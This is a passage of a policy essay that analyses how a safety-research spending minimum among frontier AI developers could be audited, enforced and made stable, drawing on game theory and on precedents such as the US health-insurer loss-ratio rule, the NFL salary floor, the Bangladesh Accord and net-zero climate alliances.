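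The restrictions on staff interviews may be the most serious ones for a spending audit. An engineer who knows that a job labeled "safety" actually tested a faster training method can contradict the label, but only if an auditor can reach the engineer without the company's help. Under the agreement terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research can't publish what it learns in staff interviews unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

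The limits on METR's access at Anthropic would hinder audits of some minimums more than others. Without customer data, an auditor would struggle to confirm that outside customers used the compute reserved for them and that the developer didn't train on the results. The ban on seeing model architecture would make it harder to estimate how much a safety experiment also improved capabilities. An auditor could still compare the reported total with the job logs, inspect samples of code and question staff.

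None of these assignments, as announced, includes checking how a company divides its compute. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute among the subjects too commercially sensitive to publish in full. But a spending audit could keep the detailed records private and publish only a percentage, as Anthropic has done for one week in July. Redactions should therefore do less harm to a spending audit than to a risk assessment, where readers need to see the evidence behind a complicated judgement.

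### The rule for American health insurers

The United States already enforces a spending minimum with many of these problems. Since 2011, the medical loss ratio rule has required health insurers to spend at least 80% of premiums from individual and small-group plans, and 85% from large-group plans, on medical care and quality improvement. Insurers that fall short pay rebates to their customers. They paid about $1.1 billion in the first round in 2012 and about $2.5 billion in 2020, after unusually profitable years.

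The regulations define the numerator as medical claims plus spending on quality improvement, and the denominator as premiums minus taxes and regulatory fees. Insurers calculate the ratio separately for each state and type of market, generally as a three-year average. Suppose an insurer collects $100 million in premiums, pays $5 million in taxes and fees, and spends $70 million on claims and $2 million on quality improvement. Its ratio is 72 divided by 95, or about 76%. It needed to spend $76 million to reach 80%, so it owes $4 million in rebates.

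Quality improvement is the closest equivalent to safety research. To count, an activity must be able to improve health in ways an insurer can measure. Marketing and activities meant mainly to cut costs don't count. The federal government tightened the rules in 2022 after its examiners found insurers counting overheads such as office costs and marketing as quality improvement. Some insurers had also raised their reported spending on care by paying doctors and hospitals bonuses with no link to quality.

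Insurers also have some discretion in their accounts, because they must estimate at year-end the claims that have not yet arrived. Eastman, Eckles and Van Buskirk (2021), in *Accounting-Based Regulation*, found evidence that insurers overestimated these claims to avoid paying rebates. A developer could similarly report compute that it had reserved for safety research but not yet used.

The rule may also have raised costs. An insurer at exactly 80% can keep another dollar for profit and administration only if it spends four more dollars on care, so it has less reason to bargain for lower hospital prices. In *Regulating Markups in US Health Insurance* (2019), Cicala, Lieber and Marone found that insurers below the threshold raised their medical claims by nearly the full amount of their shortfall. Claims rose by 7% in the individual market and 2% in the group market, while premiums did not change.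 A safety minimum gives developers a similar reason to choose expensive experiments over cheap ones, since even a good study on a small model would barely count toward the minimum.

Insurers that own clinics can also use transfer prices to inflate their medical spending. If an insurer pays its own clinic $120 for a visit worth $100, the full $120 counts as medical care, and the extra $20 becomes profit in a business that the rule doesn't cover. Google's cloud division could similarly overcharge its AI researchers for computing to help Google meet a safety spending minimum set in dollars.

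But most of an insurer's numerator is easier to verify than safety research. A medical claim involves a patient and usually an outside doctor or hospital, each with separate records and a reason to object if the insurer doesn't pay. Safety research may leave no evidence outside the developer, and the people it protects can't tell if it didn't happen. Insurance regulators have to judge an activity's purpose only for quality improvement, which has averaged less than 1% of premiums. An AI agreement would require that kind of judgement for all the spending in its numerator.

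## Keeping members from cheating

An audit that finds a shortfall changes a firm's behaviour only if the finding leaves the firm worse off. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026) quotes Dario Amodei saying in January 2026 that it is "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" under which rivals slow down together. In Gan's model of racing labs, a voluntary pledge to a common research share would not hold, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. But labs in the model choose their shares only once, so none can respond to a rival that breaks its pledge. Real firms deal with one another repeatedly, and the prospect of a rival's response can keep them to an agreement even without a court to enforce it.

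### How repeated dealing works

If the payoffs in the first version of the two-firm game are monthly, each firm gets 6 a month while both spend a lot on safety and 4 while both spend little. A firm that spends little while the other spends a lot gets 8. Suppose each firm spends a lot until it learns that the other has cheated, and then spends little forever. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger.

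Let δ (delta) be the weight a firm gives to next month's payoff relative to this month's, and let *L* be the number of months before its rival detects cheating and responds. An honest firm gets 6 every month. A cheat gets 8 for *L* months and 4 from then on. The months after the response carry a fraction δ^*L* of the total weight, so cheating is worth an average of

8 × (1 − δ^*L*) + 4 × δ^*L* = 8 − 4δ^*L*

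Honesty is at least as good when 6 ≥ 8 − 4δ^*L*, which means

δ^*L* ≥ (8 − 6) ÷ (8 − 4) = 0.5

At least half of what the firm cares about must therefore lie after the response.

Firms may give the future less weight because the race may end. Suppose there is a 5% chance each month that some firm wins for good, that cheating does not affect who wins, and that firms have no other reason to discount the future. Then δ is 0.95. Since 0.95^13 is 0.51 and 0.95^14 is 0.49, the agreement holds if detection and response take up to 13 months. With a 10% monthly chance, the limit is 6 months. The race would last 20 months on average in the first case and 10 months in the second.

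Finding and responding to a breach could easily take more than six months. If firms report quarterly, a breach that starts on the first day of a quarter goes unreported for three months. A review as long as METR's 11-week assessment of Anthropic would bring the total to about five and a half months. Two more months for the firm's defence and its rivals' response would make it seven and a half, which is fast enough only for the slower race.

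### When the threat fails

The 13-month limit assumes that cheating does not help decide the race. If four months of secret capability research would give a cheating firm a lead its rival could never close, the rival has to respond within four months, however much firms value the future. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines this problem for rival countries that pause development. Their compute keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later makes faster progress and leaves less time to respond, even though the visible gap between the countries has not changed. The same would apply to firms that kept buying chips under an agreement.

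A known end date also undermines the agreement. Cheating in the last month can't be punished later, so both firms cheat. Since they will cheat in the last month regardless, complying in the month before earns nothing, so they cheat in that month too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month. An agreement can omit an expiry date, but firms may still see the end of the race coming. Gan's illustrative calibration puts three quarters of the danger in the last three months of an 18-month takeoff period, when the threat of later punishment would deter cheating least. Cooperation does not unravel in this way in the assurance game, because a firm in that game prefers to match a high spender even in the last month.

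Noisy audits can also convict a firm that has not cheated. *Test-then-Punish* (2026) traces the theory of repeated dealing back at least to the economist James Friedman in 1971, who assumed that players see each other's actions perfectly. Suppose instead that each month there is a 2% chance that an audit wrongly convicts one of the firms and sets off permanent low spending. If the race also has a 5% chance of ending each month, the effective weight on the next month falls from 0.95 to 0.95 × 0.98, or 0.931, and the limit on detection time falls from 13 months to 9. Over a three-year race, the chance of at least one false conviction would be about 52%.

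Shorter punishments reduce the harm from such mistakes. If detection takes three months and δ is 0.95, four months of low spending by both firms is enough to make cheating unprofitable. *Test-then-Punish* describes a strategy in which players continuously run a statistical test on one another's conduct and punish only when the test rejects the hypothesis of honest play. Requiring stronger evidence reduces false convictions but lets a real cheat continue for longer.

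Even justified punishment does harm, because it consists of cutting safety spending. Both firms' payoffs fall from 6 to 4, and people outside the industry, whom the payoffs leave out, face more danger too. The threat may also be hard to believe. A firm facing a cheat gets 2 if it keeps spending and 4 if it retaliates. But if mutual neglect were dangerous enough to push that 4 below 2, the firm would do better to keep spending, and the cheat would know not to expect retaliation.

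Members may also respond to a breach with panic rather than measured retaliation. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links unsafe choices to falling behind, and a rival's cheating puts an honest firm in that position. In the experiment's game, unsafe development earns more points in every round, but mutual safety is better overall once the risk of disaster exceeds about 13%. Two players who always develop safely can expect 59 points each, while two who never do can expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster.

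### A race against a safety threshold

In the two-firm game, every month is the same. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which capabilities accumulate and the danger changes with them. At every moment, two firms each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents the progress of safety research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen at any time, and the danger may grow as the firm gets further above the threshold.

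A firm's profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at a lower rate, β, with its rival's. Two firms that pace advance at speed *g*, the same speed as the threshold, and face no danger. If both race instead, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). If the rival races regardless, a firm that also races adds (1 − *g*)α to its own profit growth. These two quantities are the cutoffs in the results.

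Fudenberg and Koh compare two dividing lines with the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the threshold as valuable as it is under the actual danger. In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is 0.5, so the dividing lines are 0.5 and 1. An outcome is stable if neither firm gains by changing its strategy alone.

| Effective hazard | Racing | Pacing |
|---|---|---|
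| Below 0.5 | Stable | Not stable |
| From 0.5 to 1 | Stable | Stable |
| Above 1 | Not stable | Stable |

In the middle row, where the effective hazard is 0.9, pacing is worth 0.400 to each firm per unit of current profit and racing is worth 0.345, so both would gain 16% by pacing. But a firm slightly ahead of a rival that will race whatever happens gets 0.345 by racing immediately and 0.340 by slowing until the rival catches up, so it races. Both firms can be stuck in a race that neither wants because the leader loses about 1.5% by slowing down alone.

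Faster safety progress, greater danger and more patience all favour pacing. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in the example, the dividing lines fall to 0.1 and 0.2. The model does not directly cover safety spending, because neither firm can influence *g*. But if a spending floor sped up safety research, it would probably also make restraint easier to sustain.

Pacing has to begin before capabilities are too far above the threshold. Otherwise, waiting for safety to catch up means a long period of lost growth while existing models still pose a danger, so the leader prefers to keep racing. A leader that does hold back also lets its rival catch up, which could be the biggest drawback of an agreement for a company in Anthropic's position.

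A grim trigger, under which both firms pace until one departs and then both race forever, can also support pacing in this model. When the danger never exceeds the upper dividing line, the threat works if and only if each firm prefers joint pacing to joint racing. But Fudenberg and Koh find that, for some values, both firms profit more from taking turns at risky development than from joint pacing, which is safer.

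### What hidden capabilities change

These results assume that each firm sees its rival's capability immediately, but developers build and use models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed lag during which a new model stays hidden, earns nothing and creates no risk. A firm that races during the lag builds a lead of (1 − *g*) times the lag's length before its rival finds out, and keeps that lead once the rival starts racing too.

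If the effective hazard is below the lower dividing line, pacing fails however short the lag is. Above the upper line, pacing survives any lag, because racing is not worth the risk even if the rival never responds. Between the two lines, pacing survives only up to a maximum lag. The figures below come from Fudenberg and Koh's formula with the same α, β and *g*, treating one unit of time as a year and assuming that the danger jumps to a fixed level above the threshold.

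| Chance of disaster in a year above the threshold | Longest lag that sustains pacing |
|---|---|
| 39% | None |
| 45% | 1 month |
| 50% | 2.4 months |
| 55% | 4.2 months |
| 59% | 7.3 months |
| 63% or more | Any |

Firms can tolerate longer lags when the danger is greater, because a firm that cheats faces the same danger as the others. The specific lags in months should not guide policy, because the example behind them uses a discount rate at which profit a year away is worth only 5% as much as profit today, and no one has measured the other inputs for real developers.

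Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before release, for example through an embedded evaluator such as METR. This would shorten the lag only if rivals still received enough information to act on after redactions like Anthropic's.

Faster detection does not always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms cannot restart once they stop, and each suspects that the other might never stop. When detection is slow, racing forever is self-sustaining and disaster is certain. When firms trust each other moderately, somewhat faster detection can make matters worse, because each firm loses little by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped before it stops too. Detection has to be faster still before stopping immediately is worthwhile again. A spending agreement could reduce the temptation to wait for others to go first by starting every firm's obligation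 on the same day.

### Penalties that do not require more racing

A penalty that takes something from the cheating member lets the other members keep spending on safety. In the monthly game, cheating earns a member an extra 2 a month. If a breach lasts six months and auditors catch half of all breaches, the penalty has to exceed 6 × 2 ÷ 0.5, or 24, to deter cheating. That equals four months' payoff under the agreement.

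| Mechanism | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit | Each firm gives money to a trustee in advance and loses it after a breach | It has to match the gain from cheating |
| Top-up payment | A firm pays its shortfall into a shared safety fund | Paying only what was due deters little |
| Contract damages | Other members recover their losses | Those losses are hard to prove |
| Arbitration | Private judges decide whether a breach occurred and what the firm owes | It can be slow |
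| Loss of access to shared work | Members withhold research or tools | The cheat's models may become less safe |

After a breach, top-up payments add to the resources for safety research, whereas retaliation reduces them, but top-ups deter cheating only if they are large enough. Suppose a developer with 1,000 units of compute owes 50 to safety and provides 30. If it only has to supply the missing 20 when auditors catch it, it loses nothing by cheating. It may even gain. If its compute doubles in the six months before it supplies them, the 20 units fall from 2% of its compute to 1%. To remove the gain when auditors catch half of all breaches, the top-up would have to be about 80 units, which is the missing 20 doubled for growth and doubled again for the chance of not being caught. The fund should collect compute rather than cash, because a developer with plenty of money and too few chips would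 gladly pay cash instead.

A deposit avoids the problem of collecting from a firm that refuses to pay or has gone bankrupt. It also costs an honest firm little if the money earns interest. Anthropic could set aside $5 billion from its cash reserves without much difficulty. But if six months of cheating raised a firm's chance of winning a $1 trillion prize by two percentage points, the expected gain would be $20 billion, and with a 50% chance of detection the deposit would have to exceed $40 billion to deter it. Deposits are therefore better at deterring routine shortfalls than at deterring a firm that cheats because it is close to winning.

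Damages are a poor remedy for this kind of breach. A rival would have to show what it lost because another firm did too little safety research. The public bears much of the risk but would not be a party to the contract. The firms could agree on a sum in advance, but American courts generally refuse to enforce one that looks like a punishment rather than a reasonable estimate of the loss. Courts could reject the 80-unit top-up on that ground, since it is four times the original shortfall.

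Denying cheating members access to shared safety research has some of the same drawbacks as retaliation, and a firm in the lead may need that research least. If members publish all their safety work, as the AI Futures Project wants, there would be nothing to withhold. Withdrawing a commercial benefit, such as a certificate that customers value, would do less harm.

These mechanisms also work only if someone wants to use them. If all the developers spend slightly less than the minimum, they might prefer not to complain about one another. Two agreements in other industries address this by giving enforcement rights to unions, whose members benefit when firms spend the money.

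### The National Football League's spending minimum

The National Football League (NFL), the top American football league, sets a maximum, called the salary cap, and a minimum for what each of its 32 teams spends on players. The league's labour agreement, Over the Cap's copy of which is titled *NFL Collective Bargaining Agreement*, requires each team to spend an average of at least 90% of the cap in cash over each of the periods 2021–23, 2024–26 and 2027–30. The minimum was 89% for 2017–20. The players' union, the NFLPA, adds in *How is the salary cap adjusted* that the teams together must spend 95% over the same periods.

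Suppose the cap is $250 million, $275 million and $300 million in three successive years. A team must spend at least $742.5 million, which is 90% of the $825 million total. If it spends $700 million, it must pay the remaining $42.5 million by the next 15 September to players who were on its roster during those seasons. The union decides how to divide the money. If the league or an arbitrator finds that a team owes money and the team does not pay promptly, the league pays on its behalf. Over the Cap shows that the league may also require teams to put money for deferred and guaranteed salaries into a separate account, which works much like a deposit.

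Since 2011, the NFL's minimum has counted only cash. Before then, a team could reach it with bonuses that no player would earn, such as a multimillion-dollar bonus for a kicker who led his team in tackles (NFLPA 2021). A developer could similarly reach a minimum by reserving compute for safety and never using it.

A team that falls short pays only the shortfall. This can work because cash is easy to count and the union has a strong incentive to count it, so a team that underspends can expect to gain little more than a delay in payment. A safety share is much harder to verify, so it would need a larger penalty or a narrower definition of what counts as safety spending.

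Averaging is riskier for AI developers than for football teams. In 2026, EssentiallySports reported that seven teams had to spend quickly to meet their three-year minimum. Players can spend money just as easily if it arrives late, but safety research done late may not protect people from models already in use. A three-year average would also let a growing developer put off safety research for much longer than an annual average would. If its compute doubled every six months, it could do no safety research for two and a half years and still average 5% by devoting just under 10% of its compute to safety in the final half-year.

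### Arbitration under the Bangladesh Accord

In 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed, killing more than 1,100 garment workers. Fashion brands and two international union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, then signed the legally binding Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. Brands must make their supplier factories fix hazards by set deadlines and must agree on commercial terms that let the factories afford the repairs.

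Under the Bangladesh labor rights clause in Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights Part II* (2013), a dispute goes first to a seven-member steering committee, which has 21 days to decide by majority vote. Either side can then appeal to binding arbitration. The post praised the commitment but said the clause needed review by a lawyer experienced in international arbitration.

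The unions brought two arbitrations under the Bangladesh Accord in 2016. LALIVE's *The accord on fire and building safety in Bangladesh* (2018) calls them the first under the Accord, and the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018) gives the dates.

| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Unions file | July 2016 | October 2016 |
| Tribunal accepts jurisdiction | September 2017 | September 2017 |
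| Parties settle | December 2017 | January 2018 |
| Tribunal closes the case | July 2018 | July 2018 |

Both brands settled before a hearing on the merits, so the arbitrators never decided whether either had broken the agreement. In the second case the brand agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories (less than $13,400 per factory) and $300,000 to a fund that supports workers, according to IndustriALL's *Global unions reach US$2.3 million Bangladesh Accord settlement with multinational brand* (2018). The terms of the first settlement are confidential, but IndustriALL later reported in *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases* (2018) that both brands had met all their obligations.

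The claim seems to have sped up some repairs before anyone paid. When the unions filed the second case, none of the brand's known suppliers had finished its repairs. A year later, one factory's repairs had gone from about 50% complete to more than 90%, though many other factories were still near 50%. This account comes from the winning side, and some of those repairs might have happened anyway.

The cases took 17 and 15 months to settle, too long for even the slower of the two races above. The tribunal did not rule that it could hear the claims until 14 months after the first filing. The renewed Accord of 2018 settled some procedural questions in advance by naming The Hague as the seat and the Permanent Court of Arbitration as administrator. The tribunal kept the brands' names secret. This may have made the cases easier to settle, but among AI developers, secrecy would leave rivals unsure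 who had cheated and whether to keep spending.

Developers could avoid the delay by requiring a firm to pay before its appeal is heard. With monthly reports, an 11-week review and a 21-day committee decision, a trustee could take a top-up from the firm's deposit about four months after a breach began. Arbitrators could spend the next year on the appeal and order a refund if the auditors were wrong. A firm wrongly found in breach would temporarily lose the use of some money or chips, and its rivals would have no reason to cut their safety research during the appeal.

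## Which firms join and which stay out

Deposits and arbitrators constrain only the firms that sign an agreement. A firm that stays out still benefits from its rivals' safety research without paying for it, so the agreement has to give firms a reason to join as well as a reason to comply.

### When a club is stable

A club is stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, applied this test to cartels, in which firms agree to hold prices up. Members have to limit their sales to do so, while outsiders sell as much as they like at the higher price and always earn more. But a firm that leaves also lowers the price it will receive as an outsider. With a finite number of identical firms, there is always a cartel size at which this loss keeps members in. In the paper's worked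 example that size is three, however many more firms the industry has.

A safety club has a similar structure. Suppose five firms can each contribute to safety research at a cost of 10, and each contribution is worth 4 to every firm, including the one that makes it. No firm contributes alone, because it would pay 10 to get 4. Members of a club contribute if contributing leaves them better off as a group.

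| Firms that contribute | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | Total for all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | 8 | 20 |
| 3 | 2 | 12 | 30 |
| 4 | 6 | 16 | 40 |
| 5 | 10 | – | 50 |

Three members each receive 12 and pay 10, for a net gain of 2, while the two outsiders each receive 12 and pay nothing. If one member left, the other two would each lose 2 by continuing to spend, so they would stop, and the firm that left would get nothing. All three therefore stay. A fourth firm stays out because joining would reduce its net gain from 12 to 6.

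The example doesn't show which three firms join, and every firm would rather be one of the two outsiders. d'Aspremont and colleagues quote the economist George Stigler on the same problem in mergers, where promoters can expect other firms to offer "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation". Differences between firms help, because those that gain most from safety research are the obvious ones to start an agreement.

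*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) applied similar reasoning to environmental treaties, which no outside authority can enforce, and found that they achieve little when many countries share a resource. The United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization gives a version with ten countries that each decide how much pollution to cut. Three of them form a stable agreement and earn 4,600 each, while the outsiders each earn 6,200. A fourth country would not join, because its earnings would fall to 5,600. The agreement achieves about 12% of what full cooperation would add.

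With five countries instead of ten, the same formulas again produce a club of three, but that club achieves 45% of the possible gain. A club of AI developers might do better than a climate treaty because only a handful of firms are at the frontier, and each exit would matter to the rest.

The result of three members depends on the version of Barrett's model, and other versions produce anything from no members to full membership. When many countries are involved, however, most sign only if full cooperation would add very little to what they would do anyway. The White House Accord loosely fits that pattern, since six companies signed a text that requires no minimum spending.

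### Benefits reserved for members

The fourth firm would join if it got a members-only benefit worth at least 6. So would the fifth, which would otherwise get 10 by joining and 16 by staying out. Each would pay 10 and get back only 4 from its own contribution, so the members-only benefit has to cover the other 6.

If Anthropic had raised safety's share of its research compute from 6% to 25% in the first half of 2026, it would have had to move about $1.2 billion of compute, under the assumptions behind the earlier $390 million estimate. If 60% of that cost went uncompensated, as in the example, membership would have to be worth about $740 million over six months. The 60% is invented, but the result suggests that small privileges won't persuade a reluctant firm.

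Shared safety research is an obvious benefit to withhold from outsiders, because members produce it anyway. If three members could keep half of its value from outsiders, a fourth firm would get 6 whether it joined or not, and withholding slightly more would make joining the better choice. But secrecy would also leave outsiders' systems more dangerous, partly to the members themselves. It also conflicts with the AI Futures Project's plan to make firms publish the research as a check on what counts as safety.

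Threat information has the same drawback to a greater degree. A warning about a new method of stealing models takes little effort to share and may be urgent. Withholding it from a firm outside the club would harm that firm's customers and anyone later attacked with its stolen model.

An insurer might charge members less if their audited safety work led to fewer claims, and this incentive to join would not make outsiders more dangerous. But the saving can't exceed the premium. A developer that paid $100 million a year would save only $25 million over six months with a 50% discount. Insurers also can't cover the largest disasters, which are the main reason for a spending floor.

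Government contracts could be worth enough to persuade a firm to join, at least if it sells a lot to governments. A public agency could buy AI services only from developers that met the spending floor. But the members would not control this benefit, and a new administration could withdraw it. It would also do little to attract a developer that sells mainly to consumers.

Access to compute would probably be the strongest incentive to join. If chipmakers and cloud providers sold their newest capacity only to developers that met the spending minimum, few firms could stay out. Google could, because it designs its own chips. Amazon, Google and Microsoft would also be refusing to serve their competitors, which competition law might not allow. Chinese developers already face American export controls on advanced chips, so suppliers would have less to withhold from them.

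### Promises that depend on other firms

A minimum-participation clause, under which an agreement takes effect only when enough firms have joined, can also discourage firms from staying out. If the five firms' agreement required all five to join, each would know that refusing meant getting nothing instead of 10, so each would sign.

The clause works only if the other firms would abandon the agreement when one refuses to join. Once four had signed, they could waive the clause and still gain 6 each. A fifth firm that expected this would stay out to get 16. Requiring every firm to join also gives each a veto. The clause could instead require members to hold, say, 80% of frontier compute together, so that no small developer could block the agreement but any large one would still have to join.

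A firm can write a similar clause for itself by making a conditional promise. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if its closest rivals could be shown to be doing so too. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that this would require several well-resourced developers, in more than one country, to stop on the same terms and be able to check one another. Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, another company would take the lead.

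*Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, dismisses Anthropic's statement as "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". That may be right, but a conditional promise can still be useful if rivals know exactly how to meet the condition. Anthropic's statement doesn't name the developers or give the length of the pause, and "we expect" leaves the company free to decide otherwise. Anthropic itself acknowledges that a credible pause needs an agreed trigger, an agreed end and someone to settle disputes.

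Conditional promises can also leave firms waiting for each other. Suppose firm A will join whatever the others do, B will join after one other firm has, and C after two. D and E will each join only if all four others do. If the firms move one at a time, A, B and C join, but D and E wait for each other indefinitely. If all five sign a document that takes effect for everyone on the same day, every condition is met. A joint signing could therefore produce a larger club even if no firm changes its promise or its view of the risk.

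### Matching a cheap step

OpenAI has already followed Anthropic in adopting embedded auditors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded auditors whatever its rivals did, but left limits on the pace of progress to industry-wide coordination. Altman replied that OpenAI would adopt embedded auditors too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. OpenAI started its pilot in November, though on narrower terms than METR has at Anthropic.

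This is weak evidence that OpenAI would match a spending floor. In the five-firm example, a step that cost 3 instead of 10 would be worth taking alone, since the firm would get 4 back. A firm that took it after a rival did would not show that it would also pay 10. Embedded auditors take up a company's staff time and put some of its secrets at risk, but they also improve its reputation with recruits and customers. Accepting them is therefore a different sort of decision from moving a billion dollars of chips out of capability research.

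Anthropic's later steps are a better test of whether rivals will make similar sacrifices. On 30 November it announced that it had put off the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that smaller-scale internal research has continued. Anthropic is also testing a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model in research to make later models more capable.

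Within hours, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become (UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) compares the two statements). A limit on a future system constrains OpenAI much less now than a six-week delay would. Musk had said in September that research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public. No rival appears to have responded to Anthropic with its own delay by early December, but they had only a few days to decide.

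Rivals also can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up because, as Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside the company saw the original training date. Embedded auditors could confirm such dates, so the small step of admitting them may make larger sacrifices easier to match later.

Investors do not seem to have reacted badly to the delay. In June, Fortune (2026) argued that planned share listings at three of the main developers made a coordinated pause unlikely. Anthropic listed on 19 November, and its shares rose about 7% on the morning it announced the delay. However, index funds also had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the decision.

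Amodei expects responsible practices to spread without an agreement, and thinks they spread more strongly from the leading company. But he admits that staying in the lead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races at once, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. Amodei himself concludes that only a law can ensure that most firms comply with a costly spending floor.

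### Firms likely to stay outside

A firm that sees less danger has less reason to join. If one of the five firms thought that each contribution was worth only 1 to it, it would need at least 9 in reserved benefits to join, instead of 6. Some sceptics have no AI products to sell. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) rejects the claim that self-improving AI systems will lead to an all-powerful autonomous system. More evidence might change a sceptic's mind about the risk, but a sceptic that joined for the benefits would leave when the benefits ended.

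Open-weight developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can run the models. They could meet a safety share as easily as other firms. A service price floor would hardly affect them, because customers can run the models on their own or rented chips. They also could not promise to keep monitoring a model after releasing it. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, accept that open models reduce the power of the largest firms but warn of more safety risks and misuse.

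Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, and rarely more than a few months ahead of one another (Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports both figures). The AI Futures Project estimates the American lead over China at four to eight months.

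How long a club can ignore an outsider depends on this gap and on how much the floor slows the members. The table shows how many months an outsider would need to catch up if it kept advancing at the members' former pace. It uses Gan's assumption that the pace of research varies with the square root of compute, and assumes that members start with 50% of their compute in capability research.

| Members' share for capability research | Outsider 3 months behind | Outsider 6 months behind | Outsider 12 months behind |
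|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 58 months | 117 months | 234 months |
| 30% | 13 months | 27 months | 53 months |
| 5% | 4 months | 9 months | 18 months |

Developers outside the agreement would take years to catch up if the minimum were low, but under the AI Futures Project's two minimums, which leave 5% for capability research, an American rival three months behind would catch up in about four months. An American developer that refused to join could therefore break up a strict agreement sooner than a Chinese developer could. Chinese developers might also take longer than the table's estimates, because they learn partly from American models.

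Members would probably leave before an outsider caught up. If they wanted to keep at least a three-month lead over a rival six months behind, they would stay in the agreement for only half the time shown in the middle column. They would also need time to speed up again after leaving.

However, an outsider's growth gives members a reason to leave only if the floor itself causes their losses. In the five-firm example, each member of a three-firm club nets 2 by staying and would get nothing if it left. Suppose an outsider takes customers worth 3 from each member and would do so even without the club. Staying then gives a member −1 and leaving gives it −3, so it stays. If the outsider wins those customers only because the members have slowed down, staying gives −1 and leaving gives 0, so the club breaks up.

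An agreement could reduce the uncertainty by releasing its members once an outsider's capability came within an agreed distance of theirs. Members would then have less reason to leave early for fear that others would leave first. But such a clause would need a reliable measure of the outsider's capability, and a member could exaggerate the threat to escape its obligations.

New entrants take longer to become a threat, because they first need money, chips and experienced researchers. Vipra and Korinek found in 2023 that these barriers, along with the high fixed cost of training, already pushed the market towards a few firms. But a strict floor would make entry more attractive, since a new firm would face slower rivals, and people might even leave member companies to start their own.

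### How two climate alliances lost their members

Membership can collapse, as it did in two alliances backed by the United Nations. Their members had promised to cut the emissions linked to their insurance or lending to net zero by 2050.

| | Net-Zero Insurance Alliance | Net-Zero Banking Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Founded | July 2021, by 8 insurers | April 2021, by 43 banks |
| Largest membership | About 30 | More than 140 |
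| First large wave of departures | Spring 2023 | December 2024 to January 2025 |
| Closed | April 2024 | October 2025 |

Legal threats best explain the insurers' departures, even though no court had ruled against the alliance. Munich Re, a founding member, left in March 2023 and cited the antitrust risk of acting jointly. In May, 23 American state attorneys general wrote to members questioning whether the alliance was lawful, and AXA, Allianz and Swiss Re left before the end of the month.

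Politics mattered more for the banks. The six largest American banks all left between Donald Trump's election in November 2024 and his inauguration in January 2025. Republican politicians had attacked the alliance for years, and Texas had been reviewing whether the alliance's members should be allowed to underwrite the state's public bonds. A bank could have lost that business for belonging to the alliance, whatever it did about its own emissions.

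The cost of meeting the climate targets explains the departures less well. Many of the firms that left said they would keep their own targets. The insurers' alliance stopped requiring members to set targets in July 2023, and the banks' alliance loosened its temperature goal in April 2025, but neither alliance survived. If the targets had been the main burden, loosening them should have kept more members. Still, a firm can drop a private target more quietly than a shared one, so some may have cared more about the cost than they admitted.

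Departures then led to more departures. When Barclays left in August 2025, it said the alliance no longer had the membership to support the bank's transition because most global banks had gone. In the five-firm example, each member of the smallest working club nets only 2, so a legal or political burden of more than 2 per member would break up the club. The climate alliances gave their members few exclusive benefits to offset such a burden, and a club of AI developers with an equally unpopular cause could be just as fragile.

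### Floors that only incumbents can afford

A group of large developers could also set a spending minimum that smaller rivals cannot meet. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei's proposal would let the largest companies write the rules and shut others out. The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* reports that critics raised the same worry after the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each proposed outside testing of frontier models. Those companies already have the lawyers and security teams that certification requires, while start-ups and open-source developers do not.

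This danger affects whether firms join, because all members would benefit from a floor that keeps new competitors out. That shared benefit would make the club more stable, but members might then support the floor for reasons that have little to do with safety.

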